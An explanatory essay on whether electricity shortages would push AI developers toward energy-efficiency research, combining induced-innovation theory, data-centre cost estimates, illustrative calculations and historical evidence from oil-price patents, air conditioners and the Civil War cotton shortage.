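# Whether electricity scarcity would speed up efficiency research at AI labs

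## What a power cap is and what efficiency means

AI developers train and run their models in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and the equipment to power and cool them. *AI energy use*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The power needed to train the most capable models was doubling every year.

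A power cap is binding when a developer cannot get enough electricity, at any price, to run all the computers it would otherwise buy and run. One question is whether a binding cap would lead developers to put more of their research into doing more with the electricity they had. If it did, that research might offset part of the slowdown in AI that a power shortage would otherwise cause. A second question is whether any developer could use the results, or only the owners of the largest and newest data centres, since this would affect who could still compete. No developer has yet worked for long under a hard limit on power, so the evidence has to come from economic theory and from cases where some other input ran short.

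### Dear, late and unobtainable electricity

A power shortage can mean that electricity is expensive, that it will arrive later than developers need it, or that they can't buy more at any price. Each gives developers a different reason to economise.

High electricity prices have a fairly small effect on the total cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW site in the United States costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt (MW) of computing equipment, including chips and buildings, with electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Under the model's assumptions about load and cooling, electricity accounts for about $590,000 of that, or 7%. If the electricity price tripled, the total would rise by about 14%, which a developer with eager customers would probably pay. The chip maker NVIDIA gives a much larger figure for electricity, up to 40%, but this is a share of operating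 expenses, which exclude the purchase of the chips.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power bottlenecks in the United States will add "months — but not years" to construction, because developers can pay more to get power sooner. Small gas turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than standard combined-cycle plants, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for the larger plants. Political resistance has grown since that forecast, though later estimates for Texas also suggest a limited effect. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data-centre permits in September 2026 and resumed its reviews in November. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that a renewed pause lasting until September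 2027 would delay about 3 GW, compared with the 121 GW it expects the whole country to add in 2027–2030.

A power cap is binding only when a developer cannot buy more electricity at any price. The market price then no longer reflects what extra power is worth to the developer. The shadow price does, because it is the value of one more unit to its user. Suppose that a megawatt of computing equipment earns $12 million a year. In Epoch AI's model, everything except electricity costs about $7.9 million, so the developer would gain from extra power at any price up to $4.1 million a year, about seven times the electricity cost in the model. If the developer has already bought the chips, their cost is sunk and the shadow price is even higher. A cap could therefore push developers toward efficiency much more strongly than any plausible rise in their electricity bills.

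A late power connection acts as a cap for as long as the wait lasts, so in practice there is no sharp line between late power and unobtainable power. The expected length of the wait probably matters as much for research as the severity of the shortage. A two-year project to halve the energy used per answer would do little for a developer whose turbines arrive in nine months, but it would help one that expects no more power this decade a great deal.

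### One site, one region, one country or everyone

According to NVIDIA, most data centres already have a fixed power level set by a regional provider. A developer with several sites can put its next machines at another site or link sites together. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) notes that the largest US power plant generates around 7 GW, while training a frontier model might take 10 GW by the end of the decade. Ostrovsky expects companies to link data centres by fibre-optic cable rather than stop at what one plant can supply.

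A regional grid can also run short. PJM, the largest US grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, according to the magazine Works in Progress. In August 2026, the Texas grid operator delayed its review of new connections after the governor called for an audit of the queue of requests, which had reached an estimated 474 GW (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers can respond by moving to another region or generating their own power.

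A cap on a country's electricity does not necessarily cap the companies that operate there. In November 2026 Norway's grid operator stopped reserving capacity for new data centres until at least August 2027. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* counts 0.8 GW already connected, which the halt does not affect, and 4.2 GW of reservations that keep their place. TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway* lists Microsoft and TikTok among the firms with existing or planned sites there. Neither depends on Norway for its electricity, and the halt does not cap developers that, like them, have sites abroad. The burden falls on companies that had no reservation. In the United States, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes tightening limits on the grids while Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers. A cap on American developers would therefore also have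 to stop them from using power in the Gulf.

A cap on all developers would presumably need an international agreement, or a worldwide shortage of something like turbines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how inspectors might check a limit on total operations, rather than on power, by measuring the energy chips use over time and multiplying it by the operations they perform per unit of energy. The conversion is awkward because that ratio changes with temperature, load and wear. More energy-efficient chips would let a developer perform more operations under a power limit, but not under a limit on operations.

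The number of developers under the cap also affects who has a reason to do efficiency research. If only one laboratory runs short of power, its own staff have a reason, but a chip designer who sells to the whole industry has little reason to change plans. The laboratory can also use whatever its unconstrained rivals publish. If every developer runs short, all of the chip designer's customers want more efficient chips, but no developer outside the cap has spare power for experiments.

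### From electricity to results

The amount of useful work that a developer gets from its electricity is a product of five factors:

```
results = energy supplied
          x facility efficiency
          x hardware energy efficiency
          x share of operations usefully employed
          x results per operation
```

Different people work on each of them.

| Factor | Example of a gain | Who normally improves it |
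| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy supplied (joules) | A site adds gas turbines beside its grid connection | The utility, or the developer's energy buyers |
| Facility efficiency (share of electricity that reaches the computing equipment) | Warmer cooling water lets the chillers run for fewer hours | The data-centre operator |
| Hardware energy efficiency (operations per joule) | A new chip spends less energy on each multiplication | The chip designer |
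| Share of operations usefully employed | A server handles many requests together instead of one at a time | The systems engineer |
| Results per operation | A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text | The model researcher |

A power cap fixes the energy supplied only loosely, because it usually limits the size of a connection in megawatts, and sites do not use the whole connection all the time. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put average use at around 50%, mainly because of backup requirements and maintenance, but warn that the figure is poorly documented. A site might therefore draw much more energy over a year through the same connection.

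Facility efficiency cannot exceed 100%, and the best operators are close to it. The industry reports its inverse, power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Google's fleet averages 1.09, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), so about 92% of its electricity reaches the equipment. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats the running of AI models as an industrial production process, gives an industry average of about 1.56, or 64%. An average operator that matched Google would get 43% more electricity to its computers from the same supply, while Google could gain at most 9%. PUE also doesn't measure what the computers do with the power, a weakness that *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) stresses, so a facility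 can score very well even if its servers do pointless work.

Chip designers are far from such a ceiling. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year. Efficiency can also improve outside the main chips. Epoch AI estimates that at peak load, a site draws 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, so the GPUs get about 40% of the electricity. The 2.44 is the product of overheads of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for switches and other equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and power conversion.

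Chips can also leave computing capacity unused even when they have enough power. During training, they spend much of their time waiting for data, and *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) notes that fetching data from memory often takes an order of magnitude more energy per bit than computing on the chip. During inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, demand also varies through the day. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 servers will work at 80% of their capability in training and only 20% in inference. These figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements, but they give a rough idea of how much room systems engineers have for improvement.

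Researchers usually call results per operation "algorithmic efficiency". It improves when training or running a model of a given performance takes fewer operations. Recent gains here look larger than anywhere else in the chain. Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, measured a 33-fold fall in the energy used by the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better use of the machines, which together account for nearly all of the fall. The factor of 23 is an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress, because it counts a switch to a smaller model as a saving and doesn't account for whether the answers stayed as good.

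The factors also overlap. Arithmetic with fewer digits saves energy only if the chip supports it and the model still works well with it, so the chip designer and the model researcher can both claim the gain. Published metrics cover different parts of the chain. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* divides output by all the power a utility supplies, including for cooling, but counts tokens (word fragments) whether or not they are useful. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) counts correct answers per joule and tests models and chips in pairs, so its overall trend combines gains from model research and chip design.

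### Direction and pace

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and the number working on efficiency rises from 20 to 40 after a power cap. The direction of the lab's research has changed, because a larger share goes to efficiency. But the pace has risen only if efficiency improves faster than it would have without the cap.

A laboratory can easily devote a larger share of its research to efficiency without speeding up efficiency work. The 20 newcomers may find that their colleagues have already taken the easy problems, or the cap may leave them too little computing power for their experiments. Conversely, a laboratory that doubled its whole research budget would probably speed up efficiency work even if efficiency's share stayed at a fifth. Induced innovation, the hypothesis that invention turns toward saving an input when that input becomes scarce or expensive, is mainly a claim about the direction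 of research.

Pace is the harder of the two to establish, because nobody can observe how fast efficiency would have improved without a cap, and the ordinary rate of improvement is already high. Google recorded its 33-fold reduction while its electricity use was still growing. If a developer under a cap announced a tenfold gain in a year, that would therefore show very little about the cap's effect. Some of the gain might also come from engineers applying known methods they hadn't bothered to use while power was plentiful, rather than from new research.

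### Why a gain under a cap becomes output

A developer under a binding power cap has customers or experiments waiting for computing power, so it uses any electricity it saves to do more computing. If a 100 MW site halves the energy it needs per answer, it can produce up to twice as many answers while still drawing 100 MW. Its electricity use falls only if there is too little demand to use the full 100 MW, and then the cap no longer binds.

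How much of the gain turns into output depends on the supply of chips. *Position* writes the rate of token production as the smaller of two ceilings, multiplied by the share of capacity in use:

```
tokens per second = utilisation x min( operations per second / operations per token,


watts / joules per token )
```

Here, watts are those that reach the computing equipment. Ignoring idle time, a site with enough chips for 1,000 tokens per second but only enough power for 600 produces 600. If a hardware change halves the joules per token without changing the number of operations, the power could support 1,200, but the chips would limit output to 1,000. If a better algorithm halves the operations per token, and the joules with them, the chips could support 2,000 and the power 1,200, so output would reach 1,200. The formula assumes that chips and power cannot substitute for each other, which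 the paper offers as a short-run approximation and does not test.

Chips do more work per joule when they run below full speed, so an owner can get more computing from the same power by buying more chips and running each one slower. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that a 500 MW site can hold up to 30% more GPUs this way. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so the number deserves some caution, but the principle is sound, and it favours developers who can afford the extra chips.

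A rough calculation shows how much efficiency would have to improve to make up for a power cap. If the power for training frontier models doubles each year and chips perform 40% more operations per joule each year, the operations available for training grow about 2.8-fold a year. If a cap holds power constant, they grow 1.4-fold. A developer could protect its largest training run from the cap for a while by taking power from other uses. After that, the remaining layers of efficiency would have to provide an extra doubling every year, beyond their existing gains, to keep results growing at the old rate. Developers also get the 40% gain only if they replace old chips with new ones.

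## When scarcity speeds invention in theory

The British economist John Hicks came to the idea of induced innovation by asking why most of the important inventions he could think of saved labour. He struggled to name any that saved capital, apart from wireless. In "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) pointed to Europe, where capital had long been growing faster than the labour force and had made labour relatively expensive. He found this more satisfying than two other explanations, that labour-saving inventions attract more notice because they cause more social friction, and that the science of the previous two centuries favoured machines. He argued that a change in relative prices is itself "a spur to invention", and that it directs invention toward using less of whatever has become more expensive.

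Hicks called inventions that respond to a price change "induced" and all others "autonomous". A method that a developer finds while trying to save chips is autonomous with respect to electricity, even if it also halves the electricity bill. Many recent gains in AI efficiency are probably autonomous in this sense, since electricity has been a small part of developers' costs.

The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and doesn't care which of them falls. Even if electricity becomes more expensive, a developer will value a method that saves a million dollars of electricity no more than one that saves a million dollars of chips. On this view, expensive electricity gives developers a reason to cut costs in general, but no particular reason to cut electricity use.

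Salter is right about equal sums of money, but researchers usually look for proportional savings, such as a tenth off the electricity bill or a tenth off the chip bill. *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation* models an innovator who divides a research budget among several activities and keeps the total cost saving minus the research spending. If two projects are equally difficult, the innovator prefers the one that takes a tenth off the larger bill. The effect of scarcity therefore depends on whether it makes the electricity bill larger relative to the chip bill, which isn't obvious because the price of electricity goes up while the quantity used goes down.

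### The substitution condition

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, separates two effects. The price effect favours research on scarce inputs, because each unit saved is worth more. The market size effect favours research on abundant inputs, because an improvement is worth more when there are more units to apply it to. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure that Hicks introduced in the same 1932 chapter. The elasticity is zero if each unit of output needs a fixed quantity of the input, and infinite if another input can replace it perfectly.

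Let E be the electricity available, K the number of chips and s the elasticity of substitution between them. The condition follows in three steps.

1. Making electricity go 1% further is worth about 1% of the total value of the electricity, which is its price times E. The same holds for chips and K. Under a binding cap, the relevant price is the shadow price.
2. If electricity becomes 1% scarcer relative to chips, its relative price rises by about 1/s percent. The ratio of the two prices is therefore proportional to (E/K) raised to the power -1/s.
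3. Multiplying the price ratio by the quantity ratio gives the relative return to saving electricity:

```
relative return = (price of electricity / price of chips) x (E / K)

                = constant x (E/K)^(-1/s) x (E/K)

                = constant x (E/K)^((s-1)/s)
```

If s is below one, the exponent is negative, and less electricity means a higher relative return to saving it. If s is above one, scarcity pushes research away from electricity. The constant depends on how productive each input already is. Suppose that the electricity available per chip falls by half:

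| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Relative price of electricity | Relative return to saving electricity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 16 times as high | 8 times as high |
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 1.4 times as high | 29% lower |

In the last row, developers can replace electricity so easily that they mostly stop depending on it and have little reason to research how to use the remainder better.

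Hicks's own chapter contains a rule very close to this condition: an increase in the supply of an input raises that input's share of total income if s is greater than one. Scarcity raises the share if s is less than one, and the share determines how much a proportional saving is worth. Hicks didn't apply the condition to his remark about the spur to invention, which is perhaps why Salter's objection seemed so damaging.

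The formula also implies that the incentive weakens as research succeeds. When s is below one, a gain in energy efficiency has much the same effect as a larger electricity supply, so it reduces the return to the next gain.

### How easily chips can replace electricity

In the short run, s is probably close to zero, because a chip needs a fixed amount of power to run at a given speed. The formula in *Position*, which sets output to the smaller of a chip ceiling and a power ceiling, is the extreme case where s equals zero.

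Developers still have some room to adjust. Hicks lists three forms of substitution: producing different things, adopting known methods that were previously unprofitable, and searching for new methods. A developer short of power could stop offering services that earn little per joule, such as free video generation. It could also run its chips more slowly, a known method that is rarely profitable when power is plentiful.

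A chip uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly, because it can run at a lower voltage. In a common textbook approximation, a chip's power rises with the cube of its speed, so a chip at 80% speed draws about 51% of its full power. A developer would need 25% more chips to keep its output constant, but all the chips together would draw about 64% of the original power.

At normal prices, this swap of extra chips for lower electricity use loses money. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that chips in current frontier data centres cost roughly ten times as much as power. If power costs 1 and chips cost 10, the developer would spend 2.5 on extra chips to save 0.36 on electricity. Electricity would have to cost about seven times as much for the developer to break even.

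A binding cap can make electricity valuable enough to justify running chips more slowly. Under the cube approximation, in which a chip's power use rises with the cube of its speed, output is proportional to K^(2/3) × E^(1/3), where K is the quantity of chips and E is electricity. The elasticity of substitution between them is then exactly one, so scarcity would leave the relative return to saving electricity unchanged. Real chips depart from this approximation because they leak some current at any speed, their voltage can't fall below a minimum, and the memory and network around them keep drawing power. The elasticity is therefore probably between zero and one, but it's hard to say where.

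The elasticity of substitution should also rise with time. Over a few years, a developer can replace old chips with more efficient ones, spending money on hardware instead of electricity. It can also offer to switch some chips off when the grid is busy, in return for a larger connection. Epoch AI cites an estimate that data centres could find about 76 GW of spare capacity on the US grid if they cut their demand by 0.25% over the year. Hicks expected firms to use up their easy substitutions eventually, after which the elasticity falls unless invention creates new ones. A chip that works well at very low voltage would be such an invention. It would make the current shortage easier to bear and weaken the incentive for further research.

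### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate the size of the incentive, suppose that one unit of AI output requires power that costs 1 and chips that cost 10, following Epoch AI's rough ratio. The other numbers are invented. Without a cap, the developer expands until an extra unit of output earns only its cost, 11. Under a cap, the developer cannot expand, and an extra unit would earn 22, twice its cost.

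First, suppose engineers cut the joules per operation by 20% without changing the cost of chips per operation. Without a cap, this saves a fifth of the power bill, or 0.2. Under the cap, the same electricity supports 25% more output, which earns an extra 5.5. The developer must spend 2.5 on 25% more chips to produce it, so the net gain is 3.0.

Now suppose researchers cut the operations needed per result by 20%. Without a cap, the developer saves a fifth of both bills, or 2.2. Under the cap, the existing chips and electricity produce 25% more output, which earns 5.5 and requires no extra chips.

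For comparison, the table includes an improvement that makes chips 20% cheaper for the same operations and electricity. It saves 2.0 in both cases, because cheaper chips don't relieve a power shortage.

| Improvement | Value without a cap | Value under the cap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% fewer joules per operation | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 20% fewer operations per result | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
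| 20% cheaper chips | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

The cap raises the value of energy-specific engineering by far the most, but the algorithmic improvement is still worth nearly twice as much because it saves chips as well as electricity. A developer under this cap would have good reason to hire more power engineers, but would be foolish to move its best algorithm researchers into those jobs.

A higher electricity price has a much weaker effect. If the price triples, the total cost rises from 11 to 13, or about 18%. (The 14% in the previous section came from a cost model that also included buildings and other equipment.) The joule saving would then be worth 0.6 and the algorithmic saving 2.6. The shadow price under the cap is 12 (22 minus the 10 spent on chips), so electricity would have to cost 12 times as much as before to match it.

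These results depend on several assumptions, and some of them matter more than others.

If an extra unit of output earns 1.2 times its cost, the joule saving is worth 0.8 and the algorithmic saving 3.3. If it earns four times its cost, the values rise to 8.5 and 11. The difference is always 2.5, the cost of the additional chips, so it matters less as a worsening shortage makes both savings more valuable.

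The assumption about chip supply changes the answer most. If a developer already has chips it cannot power, it doesn't have to buy more to use the electricity it saves, so the joule saving is worth 5.5, the same as the algorithmic saving. If it has no spare chips and can't get more, it cannot use the electricity it frees. The joule saving then falls back to 0.2, while the algorithmic saving is still worth 5.5.

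Under the cap, the joule saving is worth 55% as much as the algorithmic saving, because electricity accounts for 12 of the 22 that a unit of output earns. If developers could slow their chips according to the cube approximation, electricity's share of the value would settle at a third, so a small saving in joules would be worth only about a third as much as the same percentage saving in operations.

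If rival developers all adopt the same improvement, the extra output may push prices down. If that output sold for only 11 a unit, the joule saving would bring in 0.25 and the algorithmic saving 2.75, ignoring any fall in the price of existing output. This is close to the situation without a cap.

The calculation compares equal percentage gains, but one may be much easier to achieve than the other. Suppose a 20% cut in joules requires a new chip that takes three years to design, while a software team can find a 20% cut in operations in three months. The developer would probably put most of its additional research money into algorithms, even though the cap did more to raise the value of saving joules. But a cap may also deprive algorithm researchers of the computing power they need for experiments.

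### The overall level of technology

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, asks when scarcity raises the level of technology, rather than only changing the direction of research. In the main model, a supplier improves a technology until the benefit of a little more improvement equals its cost. A shortage of workers raises that benefit when the technology replaces labour, meaning that better technology reduces what an extra worker would add to output. The shortage lowers the benefit when better technology increases what an extra worker would add, because there are fewer workers to use it.

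For electricity, let T be the level of technology, G(E, T) the output and C(T) the cost of developing the technology. The supplier chooses T so that its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost. Differentiating that condition gives

```
dT/dE = G_ET / (C_TT - G_TT)
```

where the subscripts denote derivatives. The denominator is positive under the model's assumptions, so the sign depends only on G_ET, the effect of better technology on the value of an extra unit of electricity. Scarcity raises T only if this effect is negative.

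Many standard economic models fail this test. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one, better technology always makes labour more productive, so labour scarcity always discourages technological improvement. Scarcity can encourage it in models where machines take over tasks from workers. In one such example from Acemoglu, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5, employment falls by about half, and the technology index rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Total output may still fall despite the better technology, depending on another parameter of the model.

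Some AI efficiency research clearly replaces electricity. For example, a system that stores common answers and reuses them needs more memory and less computation. But most of the gains in the previous section let each joule do more, and their effect on the value of an extra joule depends on what else is scarce. The site in the earlier example has enough chips for 1,000 tokens per second but only enough power for 600. A 10% gain in hardware energy efficiency raises output to 660, so each watt produces 10% more and an extra watt is worth more than before. A gain large enough to raise output to 1,000 replaces electricity instead, because the chips become the limit and an extra watt is worth nothing.

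Acemoglu also derives a more general condition for technology that makes the scarce input itself more productive. With constant returns to scale, scarcity raises the level of such technology only if the ratio of the scarce input's value to the other input's value is below (1-s)/s. If s is 0.5, the limit is 1. In the illustrative calculation, the ratio of electricity's value to that of chips is 0.1 without a cap, well below the limit, and 1.2 at the shadow price of 12, above it. So a mild shortage would encourage energy-efficiency research, but once the shortage was severe, tightening it further would discourage that research.

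The reason is the market size effect, which the table above leaves out because its values are per unit of output. A cap keeps a developer smaller than it would otherwise be, so each improvement applies to less output. The algorithmic saving is worth more in total under the cap only if the developer is more than 40% of the size it would have reached without one (2.2 divided by 5.5). For the joule saving, the threshold is about 7%.

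The cap could push developers below the first threshold quite quickly. If a developer's power would have doubled every year, then two years under a cap would leave it with a quarter of the power it would otherwise have had. The algorithmic saving is then worth 1.4 in total, compared with 2.2 without the cap, while the joule saving is worth 0.75, compared with 0.2. In this case, the cap makes energy-specific engineering more attractive and algorithmic research less attractive. A long shortage would probably also make AI output more valuable, which would raise the value of the algorithmic saving. But an extra unit would have to earn more than three times its cost to bring that value back to 2.2.

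Scarcity can change the technology that developers use without improving it. Acemoglu shows that if competing firms choose their own methods and nobody else learns from them, a small change induced by scarcity cannot raise net output at the original supply of inputs. If the new method had been profitable before, the firms would already have used it. For example, a developer that slows down its chips under a power cap would speed them up again if it got more power.

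Scarcity has more scope to produce real progress when firms learn from one another or buy technology from a supplier with market power. In both cases, innovators receive only part of the benefit of their work, so they innovate too little, and scarcity can raise output by pushing them to innovate more. Both descriptions fit AI fairly well, since developers use methods that their rivals publish and most buy chips from a few designers.

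Hicks also distinguished induced inventions that become profitable only after prices change from those that would have been profitable all along if anyone had known about them. In the illustrative calculation, suppose that the 20% cut in joules requires better hardware that adds 1 to the cost of each unit of output. The cut still earns 1.75 under the cap but loses 0.8 without a cap, so developers with plenty of power would ignore it. The 20% cut in operations is profitable with or without a cap, so a developer with plenty of power would adopt it as soon as it learned how.

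The kind of invention a shortage produces probably depends on how severe the shortage is. Acemoglu examines a similar problem in pollution taxes, which encourage firms to adopt cleaner technology. When there is little or no tax, a small increase also raises output, because firms had been investing too little in the technology. A heavy tax can push investment past the point where more of it adds to output. By analogy, a mild power shortage might lead developers to methods they should have been using anyway, while a severe one would produce more of the expensive workarounds that they would drop once they had enough electricity.

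## Earlier shortages of oil, cotton and electricity

Most tests of induced innovation use energy prices, which rose steeply in the United States after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. Most buyers could still get fuel if they paid more, so these tests are a better guide to the effects of expensive electricity than to those of a binding cap. Two other cases are closer to a cap. The American Civil War cut British mills off from most of their usual cotton, and power shortages in China and India left factories without electricity they wanted to buy.

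### Energy patents after the oil embargo

Inventors applied for 10 US patents on solar energy in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how strongly inventors respond to energy prices. Popp measured this response using each energy technology's share of all successful domestic patent applications in a year. The study dates patents by application because application dates closely follow research activity.

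Popp's *Lessons From Patents* (2003), a review of this and related work, gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 technologies. If energy prices rise by 10% and stay there, a technology's share of patents eventually rises by about 3.5%, for example from 1% of all patents to 1.035%. The response builds up slowly. In Popp's model, inventors form their expectations from past prices, and each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the price of the year after it. This gives

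```
share of the full response after n years = 1 - 0.829^n
```

or 17% after one year, 43% after three, 61% after five and 85% after ten. The review reports a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median of 4.86, but the two labels seem to be swapped. The formula puts the median at 3.7 years, when half of the response has arrived, and the mean at about 4.85.

The study measures each technology's share of patents, which shows the direction of research but not its pace. Total domestic applications for US patents fell from 54,894 in 1971 to 31,548 in 1985, according to Popp's 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*. A technology's share could therefore have grown even if inventors had produced no more patents in it than before, though the number of solar energy patents clearly rose too.

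The response is also fairly weak. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, a binding cap made electricity 12 times as valuable to the developer. If Popp's elasticity held over that range, the share of research on energy would rise about 2.4-fold. This is only a rough guess, because average energy prices in the sample never moved nearly that far.

Energy patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is that inventors had used up the better ideas. His evidence comes from the citations patents make to the earlier inventions they build on. In most of the technologies, newer patents were less likely to be cited than older ones, even after Popp allowed for changes in citing habits. In the 1999 draft, a typical year's change in useful knowledge, as measured by citations, altered patenting by 6.8%, compared with 3.4% for a typical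 year's change in energy prices. Existing knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as energy prices.

Some of the early burst may not have been new research. In the draft, patents on new energy sources rose with the current year's price but fell with the previous year's. Popp suspects that inventors were taking existing ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. An AI lab that ran short of power would probably start the same way, with methods its engineers already knew about, so its first year of gains would be a poor guide to later years.

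*Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) finds that very few inventors hold patents in both clean and dirty electricity technologies. It estimates that raising natural gas prices by the estimated damage from the gas's carbon emissions would increase clean patenting by about a third, mainly because inventors already in the field would patent more. If AI researchers are as specialised, a lab that already has a good efficiency team would respond to an electricity cap much better than a lab that has to build such a team. Software researchers can perhaps change subject more easily than turbine designers, but the paper doesn't cover them.

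Popp's review reports that in 13 energy-intensive industries, new inventions accounted for only about a third of the change in energy use after a price change. Firms achieved the rest by substituting other inputs for energy.

### Air conditioners and water heaters

Patents record ideas, many of which never reach a customer. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, looked instead at what manufacturers actually sold. They collected prices and specifications, largely from the Sears mail-order catalogue, for 735 models of room air conditioner (1958–1993), 275 central air conditioners (1967–1988) and 415 gas water heaters (1962–1993). For each product they estimated what it cost to build a model with given characteristics:

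```
ln(cost) = a + b1 x ln(energy use) + b2 x ln(capacity)
```

If *a* falls, manufacturers can build the same appliance for less, which is overall progress. The coefficient *b1* is negative because a model that uses less energy costs more to build. If *b1* moves toward zero, the extra cost of saving energy shrinks, which means technology has shifted toward energy efficiency. Manufacturers can also respond without new technology by selling more efficient models they already know how to make.

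Energy prices had no statistically significant effect on *a*, the overall pace of research, for any of the three products. They did affect *b1*, the direction of research, for air conditioners. In 1975, a room air conditioner that used 10% less energy cost about 4% more to build, and a 10% rise in electricity prices reduced that extra cost by about a tenth. The effect for central air conditioners was similar in relative size but less certain, and Newell and colleagues found no effect for water heaters.

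The average room air conditioner followed this pattern. Its price fell a lot between 1960 and 1980 while its efficiency rose slightly, but between 1980 and 1990 it became much more efficient and only slightly cheaper.

Newell and colleagues then used their estimates to calculate how efficiency would have changed if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. They made a similar calculation for the federal efficiency standards of the late 1980s.

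| Product | Total gain in energy efficiency | From higher prices | From standards | From neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room air conditioners, 1973–1993 | 29.7% | 8.2 points | 7.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Central air conditioners, 1973–1988 | 58.9% | 16.1 points | Not estimated | 36.8 points |
| Gas water heaters, 1973–1993 | 11.2% | 5.1 points | 7.6 points | -1.1 points |

(The parts don't add up exactly, because the model is nonlinear.)

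Without higher prices or standards, room air conditioners would still have made 43% of the gain and central air conditioners 62%, but water heaters would not have improved. The price effect for room air conditioners is uncertain, with an estimate of 8.2 points and a standard error of 5. Some of the gain attributed to prices in the table came from manufacturers changing which models they sold rather than from invention.

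These effects are modest, but so were the price rises. Relative to the cost of manufacturing inputs, the price of electricity rose by 24% between 1973 and 1993 and that of natural gas by 69%. Buyers may also have given little thought to energy costs. Electricity prices had almost no measurable effect on the efficiency of room air conditioners until the government required energy labels, after which efficiency rose roughly in proportion to prices, as the theory predicts. An AI developer under a power cap would have little need for such a label, because any energy it wasted would reduce the output it could sell.

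### What other research lost

If scarcity changes only the direction of research, progress elsewhere should slow down. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) look for this slowdown across the US economy. They find that energy is very hard to replace with capital or labour in the short run but much easier in the long run, because research creates new ways to save it.

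Nobody can observe the level of energy-saving technology in an entire economy, so they infer it. In the 2019 working paper version, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, the formula is

```
energy-saving technology

  = constant x (output / energy used) x (energy's share of output)^(s/(s-1))
```

where s is the elasticity of substitution between energy and a combination of capital and labour. They set s at 0.02. The result grows by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009, enough to multiply it by about 2.5 over those 36 years.

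With s so low, the exponent is about -0.02 and the last term has little effect. The measure is then almost the same as output per unit of fossil fuel, which can rise for reasons other than invention. An economy uses less fossil fuel per dollar of output if it moves from steel to banking or builds nuclear power stations, whose output the paper leaves out of its energy measure. To check whether the shift toward services explained the result, Hassler and colleagues repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone and still found a break around 1973, though a less pronounced one.

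As energy-saving technology sped up, technology that saves capital and labour slowed down. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as research shifting from saving capital and labour to saving energy. Their model assumes that total research is fixed, so energy research can grow only by taking effort from other research. The slowdown is in the data, but it is the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, for which economists have offered many explanations.

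Judging by the model's numbers, redirected research was probably a small part of it. In the long run, the economy can trade one kind of progress for the other at a rate equal to the ratio of the two cost shares. With energy at about 7% of costs, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in other technology adds about 1.3 points to growth in energy-saving technology. At that rate, the acceleration after 1973 reduced growth in other technology by less than 0.2 points a year, compared with average growth of 1.28%.

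There are hints of the same trade-off in other countries. Ley, Stucki and Woerter compared industries in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green innovations, and the ratio of green to other innovations was 4.8% higher. Together, these figures imply that other innovations fell by about 1.3%, but that is the difference between two separate estimates and could easily be noise.

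The loss could be more noticeable for an AI lab. If a lab with 100 researchers moves 20 of them to efficiency, it gives up whatever those 20 would have found, and how much that matters depends on what they were working on. A researcher who switches from reducing the operations needed for training to developing lower-power chips may give up savings that would have helped under the cap anyway.

### British mills without American cotton

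In 1860, 77% of Britain's raw cotton came from the southern United States and 17% from India. The Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. British cotton textile output fell by as much as half. Mills could buy more Indian cotton, but it was lower in quality and harder to clean and prepare for spinning.

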